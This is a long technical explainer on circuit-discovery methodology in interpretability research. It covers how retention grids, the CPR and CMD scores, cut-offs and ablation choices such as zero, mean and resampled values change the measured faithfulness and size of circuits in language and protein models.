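A ranking orders the neurons but doesn't determine how many belong in the circuit. To decide, researchers keep the top $p$% of the neurons, ablate the rest and compute faithfulness, then repeat with other values of $p$. The values of $p$ are called retention levels, and a plot of faithfulness against them is called the retention curve.

The MIB benchmark uses the levels 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Each is 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so they are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Equal steps would put most of the tests at large circuit sizes, where adding a few more neurons changes little. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the circuit and may make it work, while going from 50% to 50.1% adds the same number of neurons, all from the middle of the ranking, to a circuit that probably works already.

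Each extra level requires only one more forward pass per prompt. At 100% the circuit is the whole model and faithfulness is 1 by definition, so Arad and colleagues asked the teams in their shared task for nine circuits, leaving out that level. Teams could upload either a score for every unit, from which the organisers took the top units at each level, or nine separate circuits, which didn't have to contain one another.

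### Two scores for a whole curve

MIB condenses the curve into CPR and CMD, the two scores by which it compares rankings. The names stand for "integrated circuit performance ratio" and "integrated circuit-model distance". If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the network, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Mueller and colleagues describe two goals for finding circuits. CPR suits the search for the part of the model that performs the task well, and CMD suits the search for the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures.

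If faithfulness never exceeds 1, the two scores add up to 1 and carry the same information. In general,

$$\text{CPR} + \text{CMD} = 1 + 2A,$$

where $A$ is the area between the curve and 1 wherever the curve is above 1. A CPR of 1.85 therefore requires an area of at least 0.85 above 1, and the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 0.85. Yet Arad and colleagues list integrated gradients over inputs with a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two numbers describe different circuits, because MIB picks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Good values in both columns don't mean that any single circuit is good in both ways.

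The share $k$ isn't a share of neurons either. MIB compares circuits made of edges, whole components and single coordinates of a component's output (which it calls neurons), so it converts all of them into a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $(u,v)$ is an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, $N_u$ is the set of coordinates of $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates in the circuit. A component kept whole counts as all its outgoing edges. If a component has 4,096 coordinates, keeping one of them counts as 1/4,096 of each outgoing edge. Dividing $|C|$ by the number of possible edges gives $k$.

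This makes early coordinates count for more than late ones, because early components feed more of the network. Suppose an early component has 60 outgoing edges, a late one has 3, and each has 1,000 coordinates. A circuit that keeps only 200 coordinates, a tenth of the total, counts as 12 of the 63 edges (19%) if they are all in the early component and 0.6 edges (1%) if they are all in the late one.

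### What the spacing does to the scores

Small circuits hardly affect either score because $k$ runs along a linear axis. The weights below are calculated from the grid; MIB does not publish them. The calculation assumes the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so each level's weight is half the total width of the gaps next to it. For the logarithmic axis, the gaps are differences in $\log k$, divided by their total so that the weights add up to 1.

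| Level | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Weight, linear axis | Weight, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 459 | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | 918 | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| 0.5% | 2,294 | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 4,588 | 0.75% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 9,175 | 2% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 22,938 | 4% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 45,875 | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 91,750 | 20% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 229,376 | 40% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 458,752 | 25% | 5.0% |

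On the linear axis, the four levels up to 1% together have 1.4% of the weight, and the top three have 85%. Small circuits therefore have almost no effect on the linear area, even though the grid concentrates its tests on them.

Suppose one ranking reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 with 0.1% of the neurons and stays there, while another stays at 0 until it reaches 0.9 at 5%. The second ranking needs 50 times as many neurons, but their CPR differs by only 0.03, compared with 0.45 on the logarithmic axis.

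The published scores fit the linear calculation. A ranking that recovers nothing until the whole model is restored gets a CPR of 0.25, all of it from the last interval, and a CMD of 0.75. MIB reports about the same scores for a random order. CPR can fall below 0.25 because faithfulness is negative when a circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. One version of attribution patching, which used means as replacement values, scored 0.13 on multiple-choice questions in Llama. In the same shared-task results, attribution patching of whole components scored 0.26 on science questions in Llama, which is hardly better than recovering nothing at any tested size.

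CMD can't separate the methods that score well. A ranking with zero faithfulness up to 2% and perfect faithfulness from 5% has a CMD of 0.03. On IOI in GPT-2 small, eight of the ten methods that Arad and colleagues list besides the random order have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. A score like that could come from an excellent small circuit or from a method that fails completely below 5%.

The linear area is the average faithfulness over all shares of the network, and the logarithmic area is the average over orders of magnitude. Neither axis is the correct one, but the logarithmic area also depends on where the grid starts. Extending the grid down to 0.001%, where both rankings in the example fail, would shrink the gap between them from 0.45 to about 0.30. Some software lets the user choose. The *Area under curve* page in the documentation for auto_circuit, a circuit-discovery library, lists separate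 switches for making the horizontal and vertical axes logarithmic.

Researchers who test input attribution faced the same choice earlier. ROAR, a 2018 benchmark by Sara Hooker and colleagues, removed the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of an image's pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the classifier on the damaged images and measured the loss of accuracy. Large, even steps suit pixels, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. ERASER, a 2019 benchmark for text models by Jay DeYoung and colleagues, took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words, deleted them in one test and kept only them in another. It averaged the results with the top 1% counting as much as the top 50%, so the average behaves much like the area under a curve plotted on a logarithmic axis.

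### MIB's levels inside each layer of a protein model

Pomerants and colleagues made the fullest use of the grid on actual MLP neurons, in a study of how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, recognise repeats. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and some stretches occur twice, often with small differences. The team hid one amino acid in one copy and had the model predict it, which it can do using the other copy. For the counterfactual, they replaced every amino acid in that other copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. They ablated with activations from the counterfactual and scored circuits by the log probability of the correct amino acid.

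They first looked for a circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They ranked these components by the absolute value of their integrated gradients scores, tested circuits of 100, 200, 300 and more components, and then ran a binary search for the size that gave 85% faithfulness. In ESM-3, the circuits kept an average of 158 of the 1,152 heads but most of the MLP blocks.

In the second step, Pomerants and colleagues kept the circuit's heads, ranked the neurons in each remaining MLP block, and kept the same percentage of neurons in every block, using MIB's ten levels. They ablated everything else, then ran another binary search, this time for about 80% faithfulness.

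A binary search starts from two levels on either side of the target. If 2% is too few and 5% is enough, the next test is at 3.5%, and the result shows which half of the interval to search next. Five tests narrow the interval from 3 percentage points to about 0.1. The search ended at 2.8% of neurons per block for ESM-3, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over five runs on different samples of proteins. It ended at 7.6% for ESM-C, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The grid alone would have given 5% for ESM-3 and 10% for ESM-C.

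The component circuit was already at 85%, so accepting 80% meant losing only about a seventeenth of its performance while removing more than nine tenths of its MLP neurons. Both percentages depend on the counterfactual. When the team corrupted the second copy in other ways, such as shuffling it or hiding it entirely, they needed larger component circuits in ESM-3 to reach the same faithfulness on inexact repeats.

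### Testing every size from 1 to 50

*Sparse Transformer* tests every circuit size, so it does not need to choose a spacing. Its model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, and at every token each layer keeps only its eight largest activations and sets the others to zero. For each of 16 prompts, the experimenters added neurons by beam search up to a limit of 50 and zero-ablated the rest. At every size, they measured the probability of the target word with only the circuit running and with only the circuit removed, and divided each by the full model's probability. The paper calls these ratios faithfulness and completeness, though neither subtracts a baseline.

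Fifteen of the 16 prompts reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12 neurons and a range from 3 to 49. MIB's lowest level would be 41 neurons in this model, and 14 of the prompts reached 0.95 with fewer than that. On MIB's grid, nearly all of the faithfulness curves would start close to 1 and stay flat.

The paper reports that faithfulness saturates faster than completeness, and the averages agree. Between 20 and 40 neurons, mean faithfulness goes from 1.01 to 1.03, so it has levelled off, while mean completeness is still improving, from 0.20 to 0.09. Individual prompts differ a great deal, as these examples show:

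| Target word | Neurons for faithfulness of at least 0.95 | Neurons for completeness of at most 0.2 | Completeness with 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | more than 50 | 0.625 |
| eat | 11 | 11 | 0.142 |
| chase | 13 | 39 | 0.338 |
| cry | 15 | 3 | 0.006 |
| table | 19 | 4 | 0.008 |
| door | 49 | 27 | 0.711 |
| paper | more than 50 | 18 | 0.166 |

Keeping three neurons is enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing those three leaves 90% of the word's probability in place. For "table", removing four neurons destroys the prediction, but restoring it takes 19.

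Circuits passed the completeness cut-off first for nine prompts and the faithfulness cut-off first for six. The median size was 10.5 neurons for completeness and 12 for faithfulness. So the claim about saturation is true of where the curves flatten, but it doesn't predict which cut-off a given circuit will pass first. A search that stops as soon as faithfulness is high enough would accept the 13 neurons for "chase", although the model keeps 47% of the word's probability without them.

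These sizes aren't directly comparable to the 2.8% in ESM-3. Each circuit in *Sparse Transformer* covers a single prompt, whereas Pomerants and colleagues needed one set of neurons for 500 proteins, and different proteins may use different neurons. The architecture also helps keep the circuits small. On a prompt of ten tokens, at most $5 \times 8 \times 10 = 400$ neurons are active in the intact model, so zero ablation of any other neuron initially changes nothing.

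### Equal quotas or one budget

Pomerants and colleagues kept the same percentage in every MLP block, so the block that needed the most neurons set the quota for all of them. Suppose four layers of 1,000 neurons need 5, 10, 15 and 70 neurons. A single budget for the network can stop at 100 neurons, or 2.5%. An equal quota has to be 7% per layer, which comes to 280 neurons. In general, if layer $l$ needs $n_l$ neurons and there are $L$ layers of equal width,

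$$\text{budget} = \sum_l n_l, \qquad \text{quota total} = L \cdot \max_l n_l.$$

The other 180 neurons in the example have scores close to zero and to one another, so a different sample of prompts will put different ones above the cutoff. This would make a circuit look unstable even if its important neurons never changed.

Something like this may have happened in the protein models. In the five runs on ESM-3, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one circuit, but only 3,394 appeared in four or more. In ESM-C the figures were 19,233 and 3,510. Heads, which the team ranked across the whole network, were far more stable, with 149 of 180 appearing in at least four ESM-3 circuits. Pomerants and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fixed percentages and partly to neurons that matter only for particular proteins. A single budget would remove only the first cause.

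A budget works only if scores are comparable between layers, because it ranks neurons across the whole network. An easy check is to try both a budget and a per-layer quota with the same scores. If the budget reaches the same faithfulness with far fewer neurons, most of the neurons kept under the quota were unnecessary.

### Percentages and counts

The percentage of neurons kept depends on which total the researcher divides by. Arora and colleagues' 200-unit agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B is 0.04% of the model's $32 \times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752$ MLP neurons, less than half of MIB's lowest level. A study that used only the standard grid would have started at 459 neurons and missed the whole rise of the curve. The 200 units are only 0.007% of the total if the researcher counts neuron-position pairs on a six-token prompt. The median circuit in *Sparse Transformer* has 12 neurons, which is 0.03%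 of all 40,960 neurons but about 3% of those that can be active on a ten-token prompt.

Percentages can also exaggerate a difference between models. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a circuit with 5.5% of the attention heads for continuing a range of years and one with 31.3% for completing a docstring. The first circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and the second is in a model with 32, so the circuits have about eight and ten heads.

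The two protein models are a milder case. ESM-C needed 2.7 times the percentage of neurons that ESM-3 did, but it has only slightly more than half as many MLP neurons, so it needed about 1.5 times as many neurons. The neurons that recurred in at least four of the five runs made up 1.7% of the MLP neurons in ESM-3 and 3.2% in ESM-C, which are nearly equal numbers of neurons.

Counts are better for measuring how many neurons a person would have to examine to understand a circuit, or whether a larger model uses more neurons for the same task. Percentages are better for questions about the whole network, such as how much of it a task doesn't use. A paper can report both, along with the total number of neurons, in one line.

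### Where to stop

A cut-off selects a single circuit from the curve. Pomerants and colleagues used a cut-off of 85% for components, taken from earlier work, and 80% for neurons, chosen to preserve most of the circuit's performance. *Sparse Transformer* uses 95%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these numbers, and the size of the circuit can depend heavily on the choice. If a curve passes through 0.81 with 2% of neurons kept, 0.86 with 5% and 0.91 with 10%, raising the cut-off from 80% to 85% makes the circuit 2.5 times as large, and raising it to 90% then doubles its size.

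Equal cut-offs don't even mean equal performance when the underlying scores differ. Suppose a model gives the right amino acid a probability of 0.98, and ablating everything reduces this to 0.05, the chance level for 20 amino acids. A circuit that gives it 0.54 has lost nearly half of the probability. On the log probability scale, however, its faithfulness is

$$\frac{\ln 0.54 - \ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98 - \ln 0.05} = 0.80.$$

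Measured as *Sparse Transformer* measures it, the same circuit would score $0.54/0.98 = 0.55$ and fall far short.

Another way to stop is to keep every unit whose attribution score exceeds a threshold. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did this for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, using sentences with two possible readings. "The guitarist knew the song" may be complete or continue with "was too long". "After the politician signed the bill" usually continues with a comma, but "was" is possible if the bill is the subject of a new clause.

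With a threshold of 0.1, the first type of sentence gave a circuit of 155 features with a faithfulness of 0.20, and the second gave 65 features with a faithfulness of 3.48, so the threshold didn't determine a circuit's size or quality. Hanna and Mueller chose it because they were going to interpret every feature by hand, and they say they can't claim to have annotated the full mechanism. Getting close to a faithfulness of 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma 2 2B.

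### Curves that dip or pass 1

When Hanna and Mueller lowered their threshold for the second type of sentence, faithfulness approached 1 slowly, with both rises and falls. Such a curve is expected when a growing circuit gains helpful units and suppressors at different sizes. Hsu and colleagues, who added attention heads one at a time in order of importance, attribute values above 1 to missing suppressors. Hanna and Mueller suspect that their 65 features left out many that favour the comma.

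The averaging method may have contributed to the faithfulness score of 3.48. The paper's formula computes faithfulness for each sentence and then takes the mean, but the usual practice is to average the logit differences first and divide once. Suppose the full model exceeds the ablated baseline by 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit exceeds it by 3.0 and 0.6. The per-sentence ratios are 0.75 and 6.0, so their mean is 3.4, while dividing the totals gives $3.6/4.1 = 0.88$. A sentence on which the full model barely differs from the baseline can dominate the mean of the ratios, and some of the ambiguous sentences may well be like this.

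Uneven curves make a cut-off with only a lower limit unreliable. A rule that accepts any score above 0.85 would accept 3.48. If the aim is to reproduce the model, the circuit's score should have to be near 1, for instance between 0.85 and 1.15.

Binary search also has the weakness of assuming that every circuit above the right size passes and every smaller one fails. For example, if the faithfulness target is 0.80, the scores might be 0.60 at 1%, 0.83 at 2%, 0.74 at 3% and 0.88 at 5%. A search between 1% and 5% tests 3% first and, because that fails, never tests 2%. Skipping 2% may be the better outcome, because a circuit that stops working when a few more of the model's own neurons are restored was probably relying on an accidental balance. The more dependable size is the smallest one at which faithfulness is within the accepted range and stays there at every larger level tested. Finding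 it requires the grid as well as the search.

### Adding neurons and removing them

With a fixed ranking, adding neurons from the top produces the same circuits as removing them from the bottom. Removing neurons from the *top* while the rest of the network runs is a different test, which gives the completeness score at each level.

When a search uses each result to choose its next step, it matters whether it adds neurons to an empty circuit or removes them from the full model. If a behaviour needs two neurons together, adding either one to an empty circuit gains nothing, so a greedy search has no basis for picking it. Removing either one from the full model visibly damages the behaviour, so a search that starts there keeps both. If either neuron is enough by itself, adding one brings an immediate gain, but removing one does no visible damage.

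Hsu and colleagues combined the two directions. In each round, their algorithm adds the heads with the most influence on the output or on the heads it chose in the previous round. It then removes any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance on the task, repeating this until no removal helps. It stops when the circuit performs almost as well as the full model or no longer improves. The pruning rule doesn't fit the team's stated aim of a faithfulness of exactly 1, because it discards suppressors even if the full model uses them. If a circuit's faithfulness is already above 1, pruning can only move it further from 1.

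### Choosing the level on separate data

Trying many levels and reporting the first one that passes makes it more likely that a level passes only because of measurement error. Suppose four levels all have a true faithfulness of 0.79, the measurements have a standard error of 0.02 and the cut-off is 0.80. Each level has a 31% chance of passing. If the errors were independent, at least one level would pass 77% of the time. Levels tested on the same prompts have correlated errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

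The remedy is to rank the neurons on one set of prompts, choose the level on a second and report the score on a third. MIB makes this possible by providing a training set, a validation set for tuning and two test sets. One test set is private, and for IOI it contains names and objects that appear in none of the public data. The multiple-choice task has only 50 validation prompts, so a level chosen on them is a rough estimate at best.

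Pomerants and colleagues ranked neurons on one set of 500 proteins and measured faithfulness on another, but by their description they also ran the binary search on the second set. The spread over their five runs was about a tenth of the circuit's size in ESM-3 and nearly a fifth in ESM-C, which suggests how much the sample matters.

Hanna and Mueller used the same sentences to find circuits and to evaluate them. They note that studies often do this because finding a circuit involves no optimisation, but that held-out data would give more assurance that the mechanism generalises. They had only 24 sentences of each type, so features that detect a word found in just one sentence often fell below the threshold. For this reason, like Marks and colleagues, they left the earliest part of the network intact when computing faithfulness.

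### Choosing a grid

To find the smallest circuit for a behaviour, it makes sense to set the levels by number of neurons, starting from one. The sequence 1, 2, 5, 10, ..., 200,000, followed by the full model, covers the range of circuit sizes in Llama 3.1 8B with 18 levels. That is only eight more than MIB uses, and the agreement circuit turned up at the extra levels. A finer search can then test sizes between the two levels where the curve crosses the cut-off. Measuring completeness as well takes one more pass per prompt at each level, and would catch cases like "mirror".

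A comparison of ranking methods should use the same levels, units and replacement values for all of them, and include the curves. If a single number is needed, the area under the curve on a logarithmic axis reflects differences between small circuits, provided the starting level is stated. The number of neurons each method needs to meet two or three cut-offs is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

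Even steps are still right for some questions. Someone measuring how much damage a network can take, or how far it could be compressed, cares about the difference between keeping 90% and 60% of the neurons. The 10% steps that Pochinkov and colleagues used for randomly chosen neurons suit that purpose. For studying how a circuit is distributed over the layers, having one budget for the whole network matters more than the spacing, because equal quotas for each layer fix the distribution in advance.

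Sometimes the time a person needs to study each neuron limits how many the circuit can include. Researchers then choose the size first, perhaps a hundred neurons, and report the faithfulness at that size, however low it is.

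## How much the choice of protocol changes the circuit

A circuit can pass one test and fail another even though the model, the task and the circuit stay the same. The difference lies in the protocol, the exact way in which the experimenter ablates the network and scores the result. In 2024 Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on circuits that other teams had already published. They describe an ablation by six choices, shown here with the ones that Wang and colleagues made when they tested the IOI circuit:

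| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features | Attention heads |
| What to cut | A unit, a connection between two units, or a whole path from input to output | Units |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, or a value from another input | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only selected ones | Selected |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a run on a counterfactual input | Destroy |
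| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

The direction and the set together determine what counts as success. In the agreement task, with "The parent" as the counterfactual input, there are four possible tests:

| Prompt | Source of the inserted activations | Units overridden | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | The parent | Circuit | The model stops preferring "are" |
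| The parent | The parents | Circuit | The model starts preferring "are" |
| The parents | The parent | Complement | The model still prefers "are" |
| The parent | The parents | Complement | The model still doesn't prefer "are" |

An experimenter can test whether a circuit is sufficient by restoring it in a run on "The parent" or by ablating its complement in a run on "The parents". The restoring test is easier to pass because the restored activations feed into every later unit, including units outside the circuit, which can then help to produce "are". When the experimenter ablates the complement instead, the units outside the circuit hold their activations from "The parent", so information about the plural can reach the output only through the circuit.

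### One circuit, many scores

The IOI circuit's published score is 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the protocol and measured the same circuit again:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though not significantly when cutting connections |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
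| Compute the means from more prompts | Steadily higher |
| Put the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") | Higher |

Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. When Miller and colleagues cut connections at specific positions, the median was well above 100%. This is awkward because that protocol best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had specified their circuit as connections at particular positions.

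The effects of resampling and of the number of prompts probably both come from noise in the replacement values. If a head's activation varies between prompts with variance $\sigma^2$, a mean over $n$ prompts varies around the true mean with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Resampling is the case $n = 1$. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, which would leave about a seventh of the variance that resampling does.

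Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the choice of protocol. For the docstring circuit, replacing the cut connections with mean values gave clearly better results than replacing them with resampled values. For a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, accuracy fell to 0% with resampled values. Much of this drop occurs because each counterfactual prompt names an athlete from a different sport, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer, so even the fully ablated model scores 0%. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33%, the rate for guessing. The circuit's discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

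### Averaging ratios and dividing averages

As with Hanna and Mueller's ambiguous sentences, a figure such as 87% also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged first. If $M_i$ is the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$, $F_i$ is the circuit's and $r_i = F_i/M_i$, the two results are related by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[rM]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, M)}{\mathbb{E}[M]}.$$

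Dividing the averages therefore gives a prompt more weight when the full model's logit difference is large, while averaging the ratios gives every prompt the same weight. They agree only if $r$ and $M$ are uncorrelated. With invented numbers:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
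| Average | 3.025 | 2.8 | 339% |

Dividing the averages gives $2.8/3.025$, or 93%. Suppose the full model instead gives the wrong name a slightly higher logit on prompt 4, so that the logit difference is −0.1 rather than 0.1. The ratio for that prompt becomes −1,100%, and the average ratio falls from 339% to −211%. Dividing the averages gives 94%, almost the same as before.

On the real IOI prompts, averaging the ratios gave much higher scores than the published method. By the formula above, the circuit must have recovered proportionally more on prompts where the full model's logit difference was small. A few ratios were in the tens of thousands of percent.

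Dividing the averages can hide failures, though. If a circuit recovers 0% on half the prompts and 200% on the other half, and the full model's logit difference is the same on all of them, the circuit scores 100%. The IOI circuit showed some of this variation, with scores for the middle half of its prompts spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average. Arora and colleagues also divide averages, after subtracting the baseline, so the same advice applies to their neuron circuits. The median and quartiles of the single-prompt ratios would reveal these failures without giving outliers much influence.

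### A network whose true circuit is known

Nobody knows the right circuit for a trained model in advance, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program directly into network weights. One of these, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the string "y x z x w", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

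Only two components contribute to the computation. An MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0. An attention head in the next layer averages these marks over the current position and all earlier ones. Besides the marks, the head needs each character's position in the string, which it gets through a direct connection from the input.

Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the head can no longer tell which characters come earlier. If it then averaged over the whole string, it would output 2/5 everywhere. The connection therefore has to stay. Resampling instead inserts the input from another string, but that string's characters are in the same positions, so the head receives the same position information as before and the circuit works without the connection.

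For mean ablation, the circuit depends on whether the mean is computed separately for each position or once over all positions, a detail easily left out of papers. Separate means preserve positional information, while a single mean destroys it because every position then receives the same value.

The developers of ACDC had used X-Proportion to grade three search methods, including their own. They treated the circuit that zero ablation requires as the correct answer, but all three methods searched with resampled values or an approximation to them. The methods therefore seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the positional connection from the correct answer and changed the two methods that scored units to score connections instead. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

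Trained models show a similar effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues had to keep more components to maintain good performance when they used zero ablation than when they used mean ablation.

### How far the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. In X-Proportion, the researcher has to decide whether finding the positions is part of the task. For IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model picks the right name.

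The choice of counterfactual input also changes the task being studied. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name, rather than just producing the correct name.

This doesn't make the choice of ablation arbitrary, since a precise question often leaves only one suitable option. Someone who wants to know what it takes to produce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation, because a network built from scratch wouldn't contain the average outputs of the other units. Someone else may want to know how the circuit performs when the rest of the network carries no information about the current input. In that case, let $x$ be the circuit's activations on the current input, $y$ the other units' activations on a random input, and $f$ the resulting output. If we ignore the circuit's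 influence on the other units, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)].$$

A single resampled run gives $f(x,y)$ for one value of $y$, and mean ablation gives $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$. Suppose $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$, with $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to −2 or 2 with equal chance. One resampled run gives 0 or 3, and the average over many runs approaches 1.5. Mean ablation gives 1. Both methods approximate the average of $f(x,y)$ over $y$ with little compute, and averaging over more resampled runs improves the estimate.

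A precise question must also specify which inputs $y$ comes from. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) searched for circuits for ten string-editing operations, such as copying or reversing. Their main results use means over examples of a single operation. Those examples all contain the same instruction, so the means can preserve it, and the circuit for reversing may not need the units that recognise the word "reverse". A mean over all ten operations would remove that information.

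Drawing replacement activations from a broader set of inputs makes the test harder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits performed much worse with random activations from the whole pretraining distribution than with mean activations. Activation patching was the easiest test to score well on, but it gave less complete circuits than mean ablation. We would expect this if patched activations supply everything the two prompts have in common.

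### Searching with one value and testing with another

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues directly compared three kinds of replacement value by running attribution patching with each. The scores are CMD, where lower is better, except for the known circuit.

| Value used in the search | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
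| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual values also beat means on all five tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. But MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual values, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this to favor circuits found the same way. Scoring circuits against the known circuit requires no ablation, and the counterfactual search came last in that column. This suggests that much of its advantage in the other columns comes from using the same kind of values in the search and the test. The differences in the known-circuit column are small and come from a single model, so they don't show that means are better.

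A mismatch can turn a success into a complete failure. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained small add-ons to language models so that each behaviour would depend on fewer connections. He replaced the cut connections with counterfactual values throughout. The final docstring circuits in Gemma 3 1B and in the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 had accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00. He then tried mean ablation on docstring circuits of set sizes in the same models:

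| Model | Connections kept | Share of connections cut | Accuracy with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 64 | 98.2% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 512 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 94.3% | 0.92 |

Circuits from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of the connections was cut. Senthil Kumar suggests that the replacement value matters more as the ablation covers more of the network, and these three cases fit that pattern. Small neuron circuits may be especially sensitive to this value, because testing them can mean ablating more than 99.9% of a model's MLP neurons.

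The replacement value can also change which of two circuits looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests this on small transformers trained to contain known circuits. The experimenters edited the known circuits to produce many candidates of equal size, then checked whether the more faithful of two candidates also performed better on held-out inputs. On one task, the more faithful candidate performed worse in 4.5% of pairs with resampled values, 9.9% with means and 18.2% with zeros. On another task, some edited circuits were more faithful than the known circuit but performed up to 61 percentage points worse on average.

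### Apparent specialisation for rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. It should then predict the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from all four together. They ran ACDC with resampled values three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

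Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of their combined connections on average, compared with 38.5% for two from the same band. This could mean that some connections specialise in rare or common words.

The team started with the core of connections that ACDC had found in all five conditions, added connections from one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. They describe the added connections as unique to one band, but the gains exactly equal the difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so the additions seem to include everything outside the core. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the circuit's own band and 0.733 on the others. The added connections were therefore almost entirely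 general-purpose, though their small advantage on their own band was statistically significant in all five models.

The team then repeated the test with zeros and with means. Subtracting the average gain on the other bands from the gain on the circuit's own band gives these advantages:

| Model | Resampled | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
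| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resampling, because the advantage vanishes under zero ablation and isn't significant under mean ablation. The evidence for this is mixed. Under zero ablation, the three larger models got less than 1% of answers right, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. Pythia-160M is more informative, because the added connections still raised its accuracy by 0.127 on their own band and by the same amount on the others. Under mean ablation, the advantage isn't significant, but in the three larger models it is *larger* than under resampling. It was also positive in all three repetitions for every model when the team added a fifth band of very rare words, so it would be wrong to say that specialisation disappears under mean ablation.

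Their broader conclusion is more secure, because with mean ablation the gain on other bands was still 66% to 96% of the gain on the circuit's own band. The procedure can also detect real specialisation. When the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token, connections found for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Their second task, subject-verb agreement, shows how to compare protocols properly. Only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage under resampling (0.019), and it fell to 0.002 under zero ablation. But the team tested the difference between those two results directly and found that it wasn't significant. A result can be significant under one protocol but not another without a real difference between the protocols.

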